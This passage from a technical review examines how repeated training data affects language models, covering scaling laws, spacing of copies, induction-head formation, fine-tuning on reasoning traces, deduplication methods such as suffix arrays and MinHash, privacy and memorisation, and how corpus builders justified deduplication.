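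In a more flexible version of the formula, the penalty rises with the number of extra passes to the power 1.84, so doubling the extra passes multiplies the penalty by about 3.6. This exponent is less certain than the general pattern. *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints* (2026) tested it on mixtures of repeated natural text and synthetic rewrites of that text. Fixing the exponent at 1.84 worsened the fit in every comparison and doubled the average error on held-out runs.

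Lovelace and colleagues also reduced the harm from repetition by raising weight decay from the usual 0.1 to 1.0, which cut the constant P by about 70%. Strong weight decay made single-pass training worse at every compute budget, so it helps only when there is enough repetition. With 250 million distinct tokens, they estimated that it would start to help at about 3.2 × 10¹⁸ operations. At 10¹⁹ operations, the lowest loss under strong weight decay was 0.13 nats below the lowest loss under the usual setting. This fits the role of weight decay in grokking, where it works against memorisation.

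None of this transfers directly to a small repeated pool. The formula needs a value for U, the amount of distinct text. In Chudnovsky and colleagues' worst run, N/U is 76 if U counts only the pool and about 0.06 if it counts all the distinct text in the run. The formula also can't produce a recovery at very high repeat counts, and Lovelace and colleagues say it leaves out double descent.

### Spacing the copies

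The gap between copies may matter as much as their number. If a model has mostly forgotten a document before seeing it again, the repeat should teach it about as much as a new document would. Zuo, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Train Smarter, Not Longer*, measured how long this forgetting takes. They trained a 100-million-parameter model on 500 billion tokens without repeats. At several points, they compared its loss on text from earlier in training with its loss on unseen text. Loss was lower on the earlier text. The difference was largest for text from about 150 million tokens back, and most of it disappeared between 1 and 5 billion tokens back. The pattern looked the same whether the model had trained on 20 billion tokens or 500 billion.

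They then trained models on 800 million tokens of mathematics, repeated in a fixed order, with varying amounts of web text in each cycle. Accuracy on mathematics problems rose and then fell with more passes. It peaked after about 30 passes when a cycle was 850 million tokens long, about 125 passes at 950 million, and about 175 at 1.6 billion. Lengthening the cycle to 3.2 billion brought no further gain. These counts are much higher than the four passes developers often treat as a limit.

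As the cycles got longer, the share of mathematics in them also fell, from 94% to 25%, so the experiment can't separate the effect of spacing from that of more varied text. Zuo and colleagues found evidence that variety matters by itself. Adding 50 million tokens of web text to each cycle barely changed the spacing but greatly improved accuracy compared with mathematics alone. They call the experiments preliminary and have not yet built the scheduler that would decide when to reuse each piece of text.

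The spacing between copies helps to explain the 2026 damage. In the worst 344-million-parameter run, the model saw each document again after 44 million tokens on average. If it forgets at a similar rate, it would still have remembered much of the document. But the 2022 run with 100 repeats had gaps of about a billion tokens, near the point where Zuo and colleagues found that forgetting began, and the repetition still did serious harm. With 10,000 repeats, the gap shrank to 10 million tokens, yet the harm was smaller. Short gaps make memorisation easier, but they alone don't determine the damage.

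### Faster learning of an induction-like circuit

In other experiments, repetition speeds up the formation of the kind of circuit that Hernandez and colleagues found damaged. Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues (2025), in *The emergence of sparse attention*, trained small transformers on associative recall. Each sequence lists pairs of tokens, such as "K P, R M, T W", and ends with a query, such as "R". The model has to do what an induction head does, which is to find the earlier "R" and answer with the token that followed it, "M".

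To create repetition within a context, the researchers let the query token appear in several of the listed pairs. To create repetition across training, they used two tokens as the query more often than the others. They then measured how long each model took to reach 5% accuracy on sequences without either kind of repetition. Models reached that accuracy up to about four times faster with repetition within a context, and up to about twice as fast with repetition across training.

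They explain the speed-up with a simpler task. A model receives T random vectors of d numbers each and must apply a fixed linear transformation to the last one. At first, attention spreads evenly over all T vectors, so the relevant one has little influence. The model gains nothing from focusing its attention until it has learned part of the transformation, and it learns the transformation slowly until its attention is focused. The loss therefore plateaus before dropping suddenly.

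Repeating the relevant vector B times within each sequence gives it B times as much initial attention, and the plateau becomes about B times shorter. Across training, the researchers placed one particular vector in the relevant position with probability p. The model quickly learns how to transform that vector, which makes focusing worthwhile, and the focused attention then speeds up learning for every other vector. The length of the plateau is roughly proportional to

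$$\frac{\sqrt{d}\,T}{\sqrt{p^2d+(1-p)^2}}$$

With d = 256 and p = 0.1, the denominator is about 1.8, so repeating one vector in a tenth of the examples nearly halves the plateau.

These gains are in speed, and they don't guarantee a better final model. In the recall task, more repetition always made the training loss fall faster, but too much led models to learn methods that failed on sequences without repetition. For example, if the query appears in several pairs, a model can often answer with the most frequent value in the sequence instead of looking up what followed the query. Some runs with heavy repetition began to improve on the test only late in training. Even in the simpler task, repetition across training eventually made learning slower.

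Using "R" as the query more often than other tokens is also very different from repeating a document. The model still has to look up R's value in each new context, so the extra queries train the circuit further. A copied document has the same continuation every time, so memorising it does not train the circuit.

Both results could hold in the same model. A repeated pool of data might help induction heads form sooner but leave them weaker by the end of training. Comparing only finished models would not show that the heads had formed sooner.

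### Repeated arithmetic

Charton and Kempe (2024) studied a setup closer to the harmful one, in which a small set of examples recurs among mostly fresh ones. According to a summary by Zucchet and colleagues, transformers learned certain arithmetic tasks much faster when some examples appeared more often than the rest.

The regression account suggests why a similar design could help in one case and harm in the other. In this account, a repeated example does damage through the part of its target that the model can't predict from the inputs. In arithmetic, the inputs fully determine the answer, so if the model can represent the rule, this part is zero and repeating a correct example can't pull the fit away from the rule. On ordinary text, even a good model has a loss of two or three nats per token, because the context doesn't determine the exact wording. To predict a repeated document perfectly,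 the model has to memorise that wording, which doesn't help it predict other documents.

This explanation would also fit Huang and colleagues' experiments, where training a network on random answers, which it could only memorise, stopped it from learning to add. It is a conjecture, but it would be easy to test by replacing some of the correct answers in the repeated arithmetic set with random ones. If it is right, repetition should become less helpful and then harmful as the share of random answers grows.

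### Fine-tuning on reasoning traces

Repetition can also help after pre-training. Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026), in *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, fine-tuned three models on long step-by-step solutions to problems in mathematics, coding and other fields. They always trained for 51,200 steps, with one example per step, and varied the number of different examples. The table gives average accuracy (%) on two sets of competition mathematics problems and a set of graduate-level science questions.

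| Passes | Distinct examples | Olmo3-7B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51,200 | 17.2 | 15.0 | 8.4 |
| 8 | 6,400 | 36.5 | 33.4 | 29.1 |
| 16 | 3,200 | 38.5 | 37.6 | 25.7 |
| 128 | 400 | 38.4 | 30.4 | 12.4 |

For the 7-billion-parameter model, 128 passes over 400 examples gave more than twice the accuracy of a single pass over 51,200 examples. The learning rate was the one that worked best for the single pass, so the comparison did not favour repetition. The smallest model did best at 8 passes and had lost most of its gain by 128 passes. In all three models, accuracy stopped improving at about the time the model could predict nearly every token of its training examples.

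Repetition would also have looked harmful here by the measure used in the pre-training experiments, because loss on held-out solutions kept rising as accuracy improved. A model can become better at reaching the answer while becoming worse at predicting someone else's exact solution, so whether repetition helps or harms depends partly on the measure.

Much of the improvement may come from models learning to finish their answers. Models trained for a single pass completed 24% of their answers within the length limit, compared with about 89% after 32 passes, and an unfinished answer counts as wrong. If the 24% applies to the 7-billion-parameter model in the table, the single-pass version got about 72% of its finished answers right, compared with about 44% for the 32-pass version. This suggests that repetition taught the models to complete an answer more than it taught them to reason. It doesn't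 show that the single-pass model reasons better, because easier problems probably take fewer steps to finish.

Kopiczko and colleagues also trained a model only on solutions that ended in a wrong answer, and it did about as well as with correct ones. If the benefit came from learning correct mathematics, wrong solutions should have been much less useful. They did not find a definite mechanism and describe the effect as an open problem.

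These models had finished pre-training and would already have had induction heads, so the result is weak evidence about whether repetition prevents the heads from forming. Kopiczko and colleagues found that repetition caused no more forgetting of earlier abilities than a single pass over more data did, which suggests that a well-trained model can tolerate heavy repetition for a short time.

### The text that builds induction heads

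Repetition within a context helps build the copying circuit that repetition across training appears to damage. To find out how much repetition within a context a model needs, Aoyama and colleagues generated artificial text from the statistics of natural word pairs and controlled two properties, frequency and reliability. If token A, followed by B, has already occurred in the context, frequency is the share of tokens at which A then appears again, and reliability is how often B follows that repeated A.

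They trained 60 small models on different combinations and fitted a boundary between those that formed induction heads and those that did not:

$$\text{reliability}=0.156\times\text{frequency}^{-0.378}$$

For induction heads to form, B has to follow A about 37% of the time if A reappears at 10% of tokens, and about 89% of the time if A reappears at 1%. How reliably B follows matters more than how often A reappears, because a head that copies B is of little use when B usually doesn't follow. Text in which A reappeared at 10% of tokens and B followed 90% of the time produced induction heads. Text with the two values swapped did not, although 9% of tokens completed a repeated pair in both.

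In a further experiment with fully synthetic text, repeated token pairs alone did not produce strong prefix matching. When the underlying process chose each token independently of the one before, models failed to develop it even if 90% of tokens were recurrences and 90% of those were followed by the same token as before. Near the boundary between settings where induction heads formed and settings where they didn't, heads were more likely to form if token frequencies followed a Zipfian distribution, in which a few tokens are very common and most are rare, as in natural language.

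Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022), in *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, report related effects in a different task, labelling an image using labelled examples in the context. Models learned to use the context when items came in bursts, when there were many rare classes, and when the meaning of a label changed between contexts. According to Aoyama and colleagues' summary, variation within a class also helped, and the same properties discouraged models from storing the answers in their weights. Only the Zipfian distribution led models both to use the context and to store answers in their weights.

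This suggests that frequent items don't have to crowd out the use of context, since some items in a Zipfian distribution recur constantly throughout training. But the images in a common class vary, while exact copies of a document don't, so copies lack one of the properties that encouraged the models of Chan and colleagues to use context.

A shortage of repetition within contexts is unlikely to have caused the damage that Hernandez and colleagues reported in 2022. They drew the repeated documents from the same collection as the rest of their training text, so those documents should have contained repeated pairs about as often and as reliably. In some runs, induction heads were still weak even though the training text contained the repetition they need. Accidental duplicates could be different, because a licence or a navigation menu may contain more or fewer repeated pairs than ordinary prose.

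### Conditions that still need testing together

The harm is best documented for pre-training runs that mix mostly fresh text with many repeats of a pool of data that is small relative to the model. Each experiment above changes one or two of these conditions and does not test others that could matter.

Lovelace and colleagues varied model size, the number of passes and weight decay together, but always repeated the whole corpus. Chudnovsky and colleagues varied model size and how concentrated the repeats were, but not the repeated-token fraction. Combining the two designs would show whether strong weight decay protects a model when only a small pool of text is repeated. If weight decay removes most of the damage, a developer could make up for imperfect deduplication by changing a single training setting, though the model would learn slightly less well from fresh text.

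Experiments also need to test the timing of the copies, as well as their concentration. Zuo and colleagues spaced their copies evenly, whereas Chudnovsky and colleagues scattered them at random, so some copies would have followed each other closely. Training on the same pool the same number of times, with the copies either evenly spaced or bunched together, would separate the effect of spacing from the effect of varied text. Developers often save curated text for the later stages of pre-training, when induction heads have already formed. The fine-tuning results give some reason to expect that repetition does less harm then, but they come from short runs on a narrow kind of text.

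The largest omission in these studies is a test of copying. Muennighoff, Lovelace, Chudnovsky, Zuo and their respective colleagues judged their models by loss or by scores on standard tasks. Four passes over a corpus may do almost no harm by those measures and still weaken copying, because Hernandez and colleagues found that copying could get much worse in runs where the general loss hardly changed. Muennighoff and colleagues released the models from their 400 runs, so anyone could run the copying test on them without training new models.

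## What shaped deduplication practice

Corpus builders were already removing duplicates when Hernandez and colleagues published their results in May 2022, to save training time, keep test text out of the training data and stop models from reciting their training text. The 2022 paper gave them another reason, and the builders of at least one large corpus cited it for the rise in loss, but not for the damage to induction heads.

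### Deduplication before 2022

OpenAI filtered near-duplicates out of GPT-3's training data in 2020, and so did the makers of the Pile, a public collection of web pages, books and papers. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (Penedo, Malartic and colleagues, 2023) puts the share removed at about 10% for GPT-3 and 26% for the Pile. Some other filters were crude. The one used for RealNews, a 2019 collection of news articles, compared only the first 100 characters of each article, so it would miss a repeated story with a different opening line.

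Two studies strengthened the case for deduplication in 2021. In July, *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (Lee, Ippolito and colleagues, 2021) presented two methods more thorough than earlier ones and compared models trained with and without them. In December, DeepMind's *Scaling Language Models* (2021) described the data for the Gopher language models and reported that removing duplicates lowered the loss. Both comparisons judged models by their predictions or the text they generated, so the case did not depend on knowledge of circuits.

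### Finding repeated passages

Lee and colleagues' first method removes passages that occur word for word in more than one document. They find these passages by sorting the text, because comparing every pair of documents would take far too long.

1. Join all the documents into one long sequence.
2. List every suffix, meaning the text from each position to the end, and sort the list alphabetically.
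3. Go down the list once, comparing each suffix with the one above it. Passages that begin the same way are now neighbours.
4. Where two neighbours share at least their first 50 tokens, delete the shared passage from one of the two documents.

Lee and colleagues illustrate the sorting with the word "banana".

| Starting position | Suffix | Opening shared with the line above |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | a | – |
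| 4 | ana | a |
| 2 | anana | ana |
| 1 | banana | none |
| 5 | na | none |
| 3 | nana | na |

With a minimum length of three letters, the scan would find one repeat, "ana", at positions 2 and 4. The computer stores only the sorted positions, which take 8 bytes per token, and the computation grows in proportion to the length of the text.

### Finding near-duplicate documents

The second method, MinHash, looks for whole documents that are nearly identical. It breaks each document into overlapping runs of a few tokens and compares two documents by their Jaccard index, which is the number of runs they share divided by the number of distinct runs across both.

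The sentence "Our shop in Leeds opens at nine every morning" and a copy with "York" in place of "Leeds" each contain seven three-word runs. Three of those runs include the changed word, so the sentences share four of ten distinct runs, which gives a Jaccard index of 0.4. In a longer document, one changed word would lower the index much less.

C4, a widely used web corpus, has 360 million documents, or about 65 million billion pairs. MinHash avoids calculating the Jaccard index for every pair by giving each document a short signature. A hash function turns every run in the document into a number that looks random, and the signature records the smallest number. The chance that two documents have the same smallest number equals their Jaccard index, so signatures built from many hash functions give a good estimate of it.

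Lee and colleagues used runs of five tokens and signatures of 9,000 numbers. In the usual scheme, which their settings fit, a program divides each signature into 450 groups of 20 and treats two documents as a possible match if all 20 numbers agree in at least one group. For documents with Jaccard index s, the probability of this is

$$1-\left(1-s^{20}\right)^{450}$$

| Jaccard index | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
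|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a possible match | 0.04% | 1.6% | 30% | 99.5% | over 99.9% |

They then checked each possible match more carefully by counting the tokens one would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one document into the other. If the count was less than a fifth of the longer document's length, they treated the two as duplicates.

The two methods complement each other, but some copies escape both. Suppose two 200-token pages from the same template differ in eight tokens, spread evenly. They share 156 of 236 distinct runs, so their index is 0.66. At that index, they have only about an 11% chance of reaching the second check, which they would easily pass. The exact method also misses them, because no unchanged stretch reaches 50 tokens.

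Whether two documents count as near-duplicates depends heavily on the settings. For Gopher, DeepMind compared runs of 13 words, ignoring punctuation, and removed one document from any pair with a Jaccard index above 0.8. Under that rule, two otherwise identical 200-word pages count as different if they differ in two words that are far enough apart, because each changed word alters 13 runs.

### What the 2021 studies found

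Lee and colleagues applied both methods to four public datasets. Two of them, C4 and RealNews, had already been through simpler deduplication.

| Dataset | Near-duplicates (% of training examples) | Repeated passages (% of training tokens) | Validation examples with a near-duplicate in training (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| C4 (web pages) | 3.04 | 7.18 | 4.60 |
| RealNews (news articles) | 13.63 | 19.4 | 14.35 |
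| LM1B (single sentences from news) | 4.86 | 0.76 | 4.92 |
| Wiki-40B (English Wikipedia) | 0.39 | 2.76 | 0.72 |

The last column matters when measuring the harm from repetition, because a model that memorises more gets a better score on test text that also occurs in its training data. Transformer-XL, an existing model trained on LM1B, had a perplexity (the exponential of the loss) of 10.1 on test sentences with near-duplicates in its training data and 23.6 on the others.

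Lee and colleagues then trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on the original C4 and on versions deduplicated by each method. They generated 100,000 samples from each model and measured the share of tokens that belonged to a 50-token passage copied exactly from the training data. After one epoch, the share was 1.93% for the original data, 0.19% after near-duplicate removal and 0.14% after exact-passage removal. After two epochs, it was 1.57%, 0.26% and 0.17%, so the often-quoted tenfold reduction had shrunk to between six- and ninefold.

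The effect on prediction was smaller. On C4's own validation text, models trained on the original and deduplicated data did about equally well. On Wikipedia text, removing repeated passages lowered the large model's perplexity by almost 3 points. Chance differences between training runs of a smaller model were about 1 point. Lee and colleagues conclude that deduplication doesn't harm perplexity and sometimes improves it, and add that it saves training time because it shrinks the datasets by up to 19%.

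This modest result is compatible with the larger damage that Hernandez and colleagues found a year later, because C4's duplicates mostly repeat too few or too many times to do much harm. For a 1.5-billion-parameter model, their 2022 formulas give a harmful range of about 30 to 1,300 repeats. Most groups of near-duplicates in C4 were pairs, so a model trained for two epochs would see nearly the same text four times. At the other extreme, one 61-word sentence about wedding designs appeared 61,036 times. The comparison is only rough, because Lee and colleagues do not report how much text fell between these extremes and the formulas come from shorter training runs.

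Later papers have sometimes overstated the 2021 evidence. For example, Hernandez and colleagues cite Lee and colleagues for the claim that duplicates greatly impair performance on downstream tasks, such as answering questions. But Lee and colleagues wrote that they did not focus on downstream tasks and instead measured perplexity and copied output.

DeepMind's tests for Gopher come closer to showing a general benefit. The researchers trained 1.4-billion-parameter models on successive versions of the company's web corpus and measured their loss on three other datasets. Filtering out low-quality pages helped most, and *Scaling Language Models* reports that deduplication then brought substantial further improvements. To save time, the researchers cut every version down to 5 GB of text. They note that this probably understates the benefit of deduplication, since a larger corpus contains more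 duplicates.

The small samples also make it unclear why deduplication helped. If a page has one duplicate in the corpus, a random 1% sample that includes the page has only a 1% chance of including the duplicate. Such samples would contain few of these pairs, so much of the improvement may have come from removing text with thousands of copies, or from changing the mix of pages. Lee and colleagues found that much of the near-duplicate text in C4 was computer-generated, differing only in names, dates and products. Deduplication removes a lot of this text, so it also works as a quality filter. Because an improvement after deduplication can come from this filtering, measuring the harm from repetition directly requires an experiment like the one from 2022, where the repeated documents were a random sample of the corpus.

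### The privacy motive

Models can reproduce personal information from their training data, and duplicates make this far more likely. Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022), in *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models*, counted how often passages occurred in the training data of models with 117 million to 1.5 billion parameters, and how often the models generated them. The models generated a passage with 10 copies about 1,000 times as often as a passage with one. At that rate, doubling the number of copies makes the models about eight times as likely to generate a passage. Training for twice as many epochs roughly tripled how often they generated passages, regardless of the number of copies.

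They also generated a million samples from each of two models that Lee and colleagues had trained. The model trained on the original C4 reproduced 1,427,212 different training passages of 400 characters, and the one trained on data without repeated passages reproduced 68,090, about 21 times fewer. An attacker also has to work out which generated passages are real training data, and the standard methods did little better than guessing for passages that occurred only once.

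Privacy concerns support stricter deduplication than the loss results do. Held-out loss is worst at an intermediate repeat count, so a developer who cared only about loss could accept a few copies of a document, or even 10,000 copies of a very small pool. However, the risk that a model will reproduce a passage keeps rising with the number of copies, and text repeated 10,000 times would be among the easiest to extract.

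Kandpal and colleagues first released their paper three months before Hernandez and colleagues released theirs, and they cite the Hernandez paper in a later version. They mention the damage at intermediate repeat counts and the suggestion that memorising uses up capacity, but they don't mention the induction heads.

### What corpus builders cited

The 2022 paper's influence is easiest to trace in RefinedWeb, a corpus of about 5 trillion tokens that the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi and its partners built for the Falcon models. Penedo and colleagues used MinHash and also removed exact repeated passages, discarding about half of the text that passed their quality filters. They say the work of Lee and colleagues inspired this strictness.

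Penedo and colleagues cite Hernandez and colleagues for two further points. The first, for which they also cite Lee and colleagues, is that duplicates can favour memorisation over generalisation. This point comes closest to the evidence from inside models, because Hernandez and colleagues treat induction heads as an example of a mechanism for generalisation, but Penedo and colleagues do not mention the heads there. The second is that repeats do more harm in larger models. Penedo and colleagues write that a hundred copies hurt a model with 1 billion parameters, and that even a few could have a disproportionate effect on a model with 175 billion.

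The second figure comes from extrapolating far beyond the models of 2022. Penedo and colleagues wanted a corpus for models with 40 to 200 billion parameters, trained on trillions of tokens, so this figure, the least certain in the 2022 paper, was the most relevant to their plans. They would probably have deduplicated strictly even without this figure, given how much they credit Lee and colleagues.

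Other dataset builders give similar reasons for deduplicating. *The BigScience ROOTS Corpus* (2023), which describes a multilingual collection, cites Lee and colleagues for better performance and Kandpal and colleagues for less memorisation. Its explanation does not cite the 2022 experiments. *MAP-Neo* (2024), a report on a family of bilingual models, mentions performance, memorisation and training efficiency. *GneissWeb* (2025), which describes a further cleaning of the FineWeb corpus, mentions performance and memorisation.

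| Data | What the builders removed | Reasons they gave |
|---|---|---|
| Gopher (2021) | Exact and near-duplicate documents | Lower loss in their own tests |
| ROOTS (2023) | Near-duplicate documents and long documents with shared passages | Performance, memorisation |
| RefinedWeb (2023) | Near-duplicate documents and repeated passages | Performance, memorisation, greater harm in larger models |
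| MAP-Neo (2024) | Exact and near-duplicate documents, repeated paragraphs and passages | Performance, memorisation, efficiency |
| GneissWeb (2025) | Repeated passages left in FineWeb | Performance, memorisation |

None of these reasons involves a copying test, a prefix-matching score or induction heads. Hernandez and colleagues hoped to offer "potential diagnostics" to people who design large datasets, but their paper mentions no resulting change to Anthropic's own data. Five datasets are a small sample, and companies publish little about how they prepare training text, so such tests may have influenced unpublished decisions.

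Zuo et al. make a stronger claim, that the findings of Hernandez et al. and Lee et al. "motivated aggressive deduplication pipelines". They don't name a pipeline or quote its builders, but they work at the institute that led RefinedWeb, so they may know more about its history than has been published. Even if the claim is right, it is about the evidence that repetition harms generalisation, which a builder could accept without believing anything about induction heads.

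Both standard deduplication methods were in use before 2022, so the induction-head result can't explain why builders adopted them. It could have persuaded builders to deduplicate more strictly, and would have been a good reason to, because copying suffered badly in runs where the general loss barely changed. Evidence that it did would be a document showing that builders tightened a filter because a model copied badly.

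### A filter that affects copying directly

Some corpus builders remove web pages that repeat themselves too much, which bears closely on induction heads, though they do it for other reasons. DeepMind compared documents with one another for Gopher, but it also filtered out a page if, for example, more than 30% of its lines were duplicates or repeated runs of ten words made up more than 10% of its characters. Penedo and colleagues adopted the same rules for RefinedWeb.

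Models need repetition within a context to form induction heads, so a filter that removed all of it could damage copying, even though the corpus would look cleaner.

The Gopher thresholds are probably too loose to harm copying by removing ordinary repetition. They target pages with long repeated stretches, and an ordinary article that mentions the same names and phrases many times would pass. *Scaling Language Models* justifies the rules on the grounds that repetitive pages are of poor quality and that language models tend to repeat themselves when they generate text. DeepMind tested its data by measuring loss on other datasets, which would not show separately whether copying had improved or worsened. It would therefore be worth testing copying before tightening these rules.

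### Copies that builders keep

Strict deduplication does not always help. Penedo and colleagues report that the developers of Pythia, a set of models made for research, found that deduplicating the Pile had little effect on zero-shot performance, meaning accuracy on tasks without examples in the prompt. Penedo and colleagues suggest that deduplication may matter less for curated collections such as the Pile than for web pages.

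The Pile's makers had also already removed near-duplicates, so the second round may have had less left to improve. The result doesn't show that copying was unaffected either, since zero-shot accuracy mostly measures other abilities. It would be useful to compare prefix-matching scores and copying test results between models trained on the two versions of the Pile, because the models differ mainly in how much their training text repeats.

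FineWeb's builders chose to leave some duplicates in. Common Crawl, the usual source of web text, publishes a new snapshot of the web every month or two. *GneissWeb* describes FineWeb's method as removing near-duplicates within each snapshot separately, so a page that appeared unchanged in 20 snapshots could remain in the corpus 20 times. Zuo and colleagues cite FineWeb and RefinedWeb as evidence that controlled duplication of selected web text can improve performance.

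*GneissWeb* then applies the exact-passage method to FineWeb, but it divides each snapshot into parts and deduplicates each part separately. It keeps the first occurrence of a passage in each part, so a licence that appears throughout the snapshot remains once per part. Dividing the data makes the sorting manageable, but it leaves more copies of the most common passages.

Builders of other corpora have deduplicated different units of text. According to *The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models* (2024), the makers of Dolma removed exact copies of documents and paragraphs. Chudnovsky and colleagues describe Dolma, FineWeb-Edu, DataComp-LM and RedPajama-v2 as aggressively deduplicated. Readers can infer little from that description about how often text still repeats, because a corpus without repeated paragraphs can still contain near-duplicate pages, and one without near-duplicates within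 a snapshot can still contain the same page from several snapshots.

Developers also repeat text deliberately after removing accidental copies. Penedo and colleagues say that developers most often use curated sources one to five times. Zuo and colleagues report a limit of 4 to 7 passes for OLMo 3, an open model from 2025. They also report that Microsoft's Phi-4 gained from up to 12 passes over synthetic text. For SmolLM2, a small open model, improvement levelled off early when its developers repeated mathematical text about ten times. Most of these counts exceed the four passes over a whole corpus that Muennighoff and colleagues found almost harmless.

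Removing copies is compatible with adding others later, because deduplication lets the developer decide how often each source appears. Without it, a document's influence on the model depends on how many websites happened to copy it, which is why a sentence about wedding designs appeared 61,036 times in C4. The low counts also keep most deliberate repetition outside the harmful range measured in small models, though this doesn't show that it is safe in very large ones.

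Removing copies can also cause problems. Lee and colleagues point out that statements of authorship often recur across documents, so a filter may delete the attribution and leave the text it belonged to. Models may also need to memorise facts to answer questions without a reference text. The builders of ROOTS found that their near-duplicate filter, SimHash, wrongly matched long documents that used similar words. They stopped using it to discard documents longer than 6,000 characters and searched those for shared passages instead.

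### Duplicates in meaning

All of these filters compare wording, so they would treat an article and its French translation as unrelated. Kazdan and colleagues argue that comparing wording becomes less appropriate as models grow, because a capable model learns much the same thing from both versions.

The researchers used gradients to test this. A gradient is the list of changes to a model's weights that would most quickly lower its loss on a document. If two documents have gradients that point in similar directions, training on either changes the model in a similar way. The researchers took 1,000 documents from FineWeb-Edu-Dedup and altered them in several ways, such as translating them into Chinese, French or German, deleting 5% of the words, or capitalising every other letter. They then compared each document's gradient with the gradients of its altered version and of unrelated English documents.

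In the smaller models, an English document was often at least as similar to an unrelated English document as to its own translation. These models responded mainly to the language and to surface features such as capital letters. In more capable models, the document was consistently more similar to its translation. The same change occurred during training, and larger models reached it in fewer steps.

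Kazdan and colleagues also looked for documents with similar meanings in the corpus itself. They used a separate model to represent the meaning of each of its 192 million documents as a vector, then measured the distance from each document to its nearest neighbour in samples of different sizes. This distance shrinks as any sample grows. Up to about a million documents it shrank at a steady rate, but above 10 million it shrank much faster than that trend predicted. In a corpus of synthetic text, the faster shrinkage appeared at about a tenth of that size, which is a concern because developers increasingly use synthetic text to supplement human writing.

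They combine these ideas in a formula for the number of documents that would provide as much independent training signal if none of them overlapped:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+\rho\,(n-1)/K}$$

Here n is the number of documents in training, K is the number of distinct meanings among them, and ρ is the share of the variation in gradients that depends on meaning rather than wording. Suppose a corpus has 10 million documents, all worded differently, but only 1 million distinct meanings.

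| ρ | Effective number of documents |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10 million |
| 0.01 | 9.1 million |
| 0.1 | 5 million |
| 0.5 | 1.7 million |
| 1 | 0.9 million |

A model that responds only to wording benefits fully from all 10 million. If ρ rises as models become more capable, as the gradient measurements suggest, the same corpus is effectively smaller for a better model.

The evidence that duplicates in meaning harm models is much weaker than the evidence that models recognise them. Kazdan and colleagues could not afford to train models large enough to recognise such duplicates, so they used exact copies as what they call a pessimistic stand-in. They drew training documents at random from pools of 100,000 to 100 million and found that small pools hardly affected the smallest models but increasingly harmed larger ones.

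The larger models also trained on more text, so they repeated the same pool more often. If a document has about 1,000 tokens, a pool of 100,000 documents gives the 34-million-parameter model about 7 passes and the 344-million-parameter model about 69. The growing harm could come from the extra passes, and we can infer little from it about translations or paraphrases.

Translations may also be less harmful than exact copies. In the regression account, the damage comes from peculiarities that every copy shares. A translation keeps a document's meaning but changes its wording, so the peculiarities of the wording would tend to average out, and a model trained on both versions might generalise better than one trained twice on either version.

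A direct test would compare three training runs in which a tenth of the tokens came from exact copies in the first, paraphrases of the same documents in the second, and unrelated documents in the third. If paraphrases were nearly as harmful as copies, builders would need filters that compare meaning, which researchers had already proposed by 2023, according to Penedo and colleagues. How strict the filter should be would then depend on the model, since a filter strict enough for a large model might discard text that a smaller one could still learn from.

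## Diagnosing a data fault from inside the model

Corpus builders look for repetition by comparing documents before training. Hernandez and colleagues hoped their results would also help developers diagnose it afterwards by examining the trained model. Diagnosis involves noticing that something is wrong, identifying repetition as the cause, finding the repeated documents, and choosing a remedy.

Suppose a bug in a data loader feeds one file of news articles to a model 100 times. An unusually high loss might alert the developers, but a badly chosen learning rate could also raise the loss. If they suspect repetition, they still have to find the file and decide whether to restart the run, return to an earlier checkpoint or carry on without the file.

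| Signal | Noticing a problem | Identifying repetition | Finding the documents | Choosing a remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out loss against a scaling law | Good, given clean runs to compare with | Weak from one model, better from several sizes | No | Measures the cost of the fault |
| Training loss on the repeated pool | Only for a known pool | Fairly good | No, it requires them | Helps to decide whether known repeats matter |
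| Copying test | Good, even when few tokens are repeats | Weak | No | Can confirm that copying has recovered |
| Prefix-matching score | Fair | Weak | No | Might reveal whether the circuit survives |
| Duplicate count | Works before training, but doesn't measure harm | Establishes repetition, not harm | Yes | Lists what to remove |

These ratings are judgements based on separate experiments. No published study appears to compare the five signals on training runs with known faults.

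### What the losses can reveal

To detect a problem from held-out loss, a developer needs to know what the loss should have been, usually from a curve fitted to smaller runs on clean data. A run whose loss is well above the curve has a problem, but the cause could be repeated data, bad text or a poor training setting.

Comparing models of several sizes gives better evidence about the cause. When 10% of the training tokens came from data repeated 1,220 times, Hernandez and colleagues' models of 10 to 100 million parameters performed like models 0.55 times their size. At a billion parameters, the figure rose to 0.8. Few other faults would do the most harm at medium sizes and then fade, so this pattern suggests repetition. However, a developer will see it only by training every size on the same pool of data with the same repeat count. Small trial runs on a random tenth of the corpus would hide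 the fault, because each document would keep only about a tenth of its copies.

*K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open language models, describes a method that could detect a problem earlier. Its developers trained four models, from 3.7 billion to 36 billion parameters, on the same 22 trillion tokens and scaled their training settings together. After normalisation, the four loss curves were nearly identical, so the developers could notice a run departing from the shared curve long before it finished. But a fault in the shared data that slowed all four models equally might leave the curves matching.

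Hernandez and colleagues offer a "practical diagnostic" for harmful repetition, which is a training loss on the repeated documents that approaches zero. Calculating it involves no inspection of the network's internals, and a developer can do so only after someone has identified the repeated documents.

Tracking the loss on repeated documents is more useful when the repetition is deliberate. A developer who repeats Wikipedia five times knows exactly which documents to track and mainly wants to know whether the repetition is becoming harmful. Even then, a loss near zero can be a false alarm. A tiny pool repeated 10,000 times also has a very low loss but does less harm, and standard licence text is easy to predict even without repetition. Comparing the pool's loss with the loss on similar documents that appear only once would help identify text that is easy to predict.

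A developer could also run the diagnostic in reverse. The training program already calculates the loss on every document, so it could list long documents with a loss near zero. An original news article on that list has probably appeared many times before. Pages that repeat themselves would also have low losses, because the model can copy from earlier in the page. To exclude them, the program could count only tokens that don't complete an earlier pair, a rule that Şahin and colleagues developed for a different purpose. This is only a proposal, and it would miss documents that the model has not yet memorised, but it would find documents without anyone having to know the pool in advance.

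### From a low score to a cause

A diagnosis based on induction heads would go like this.

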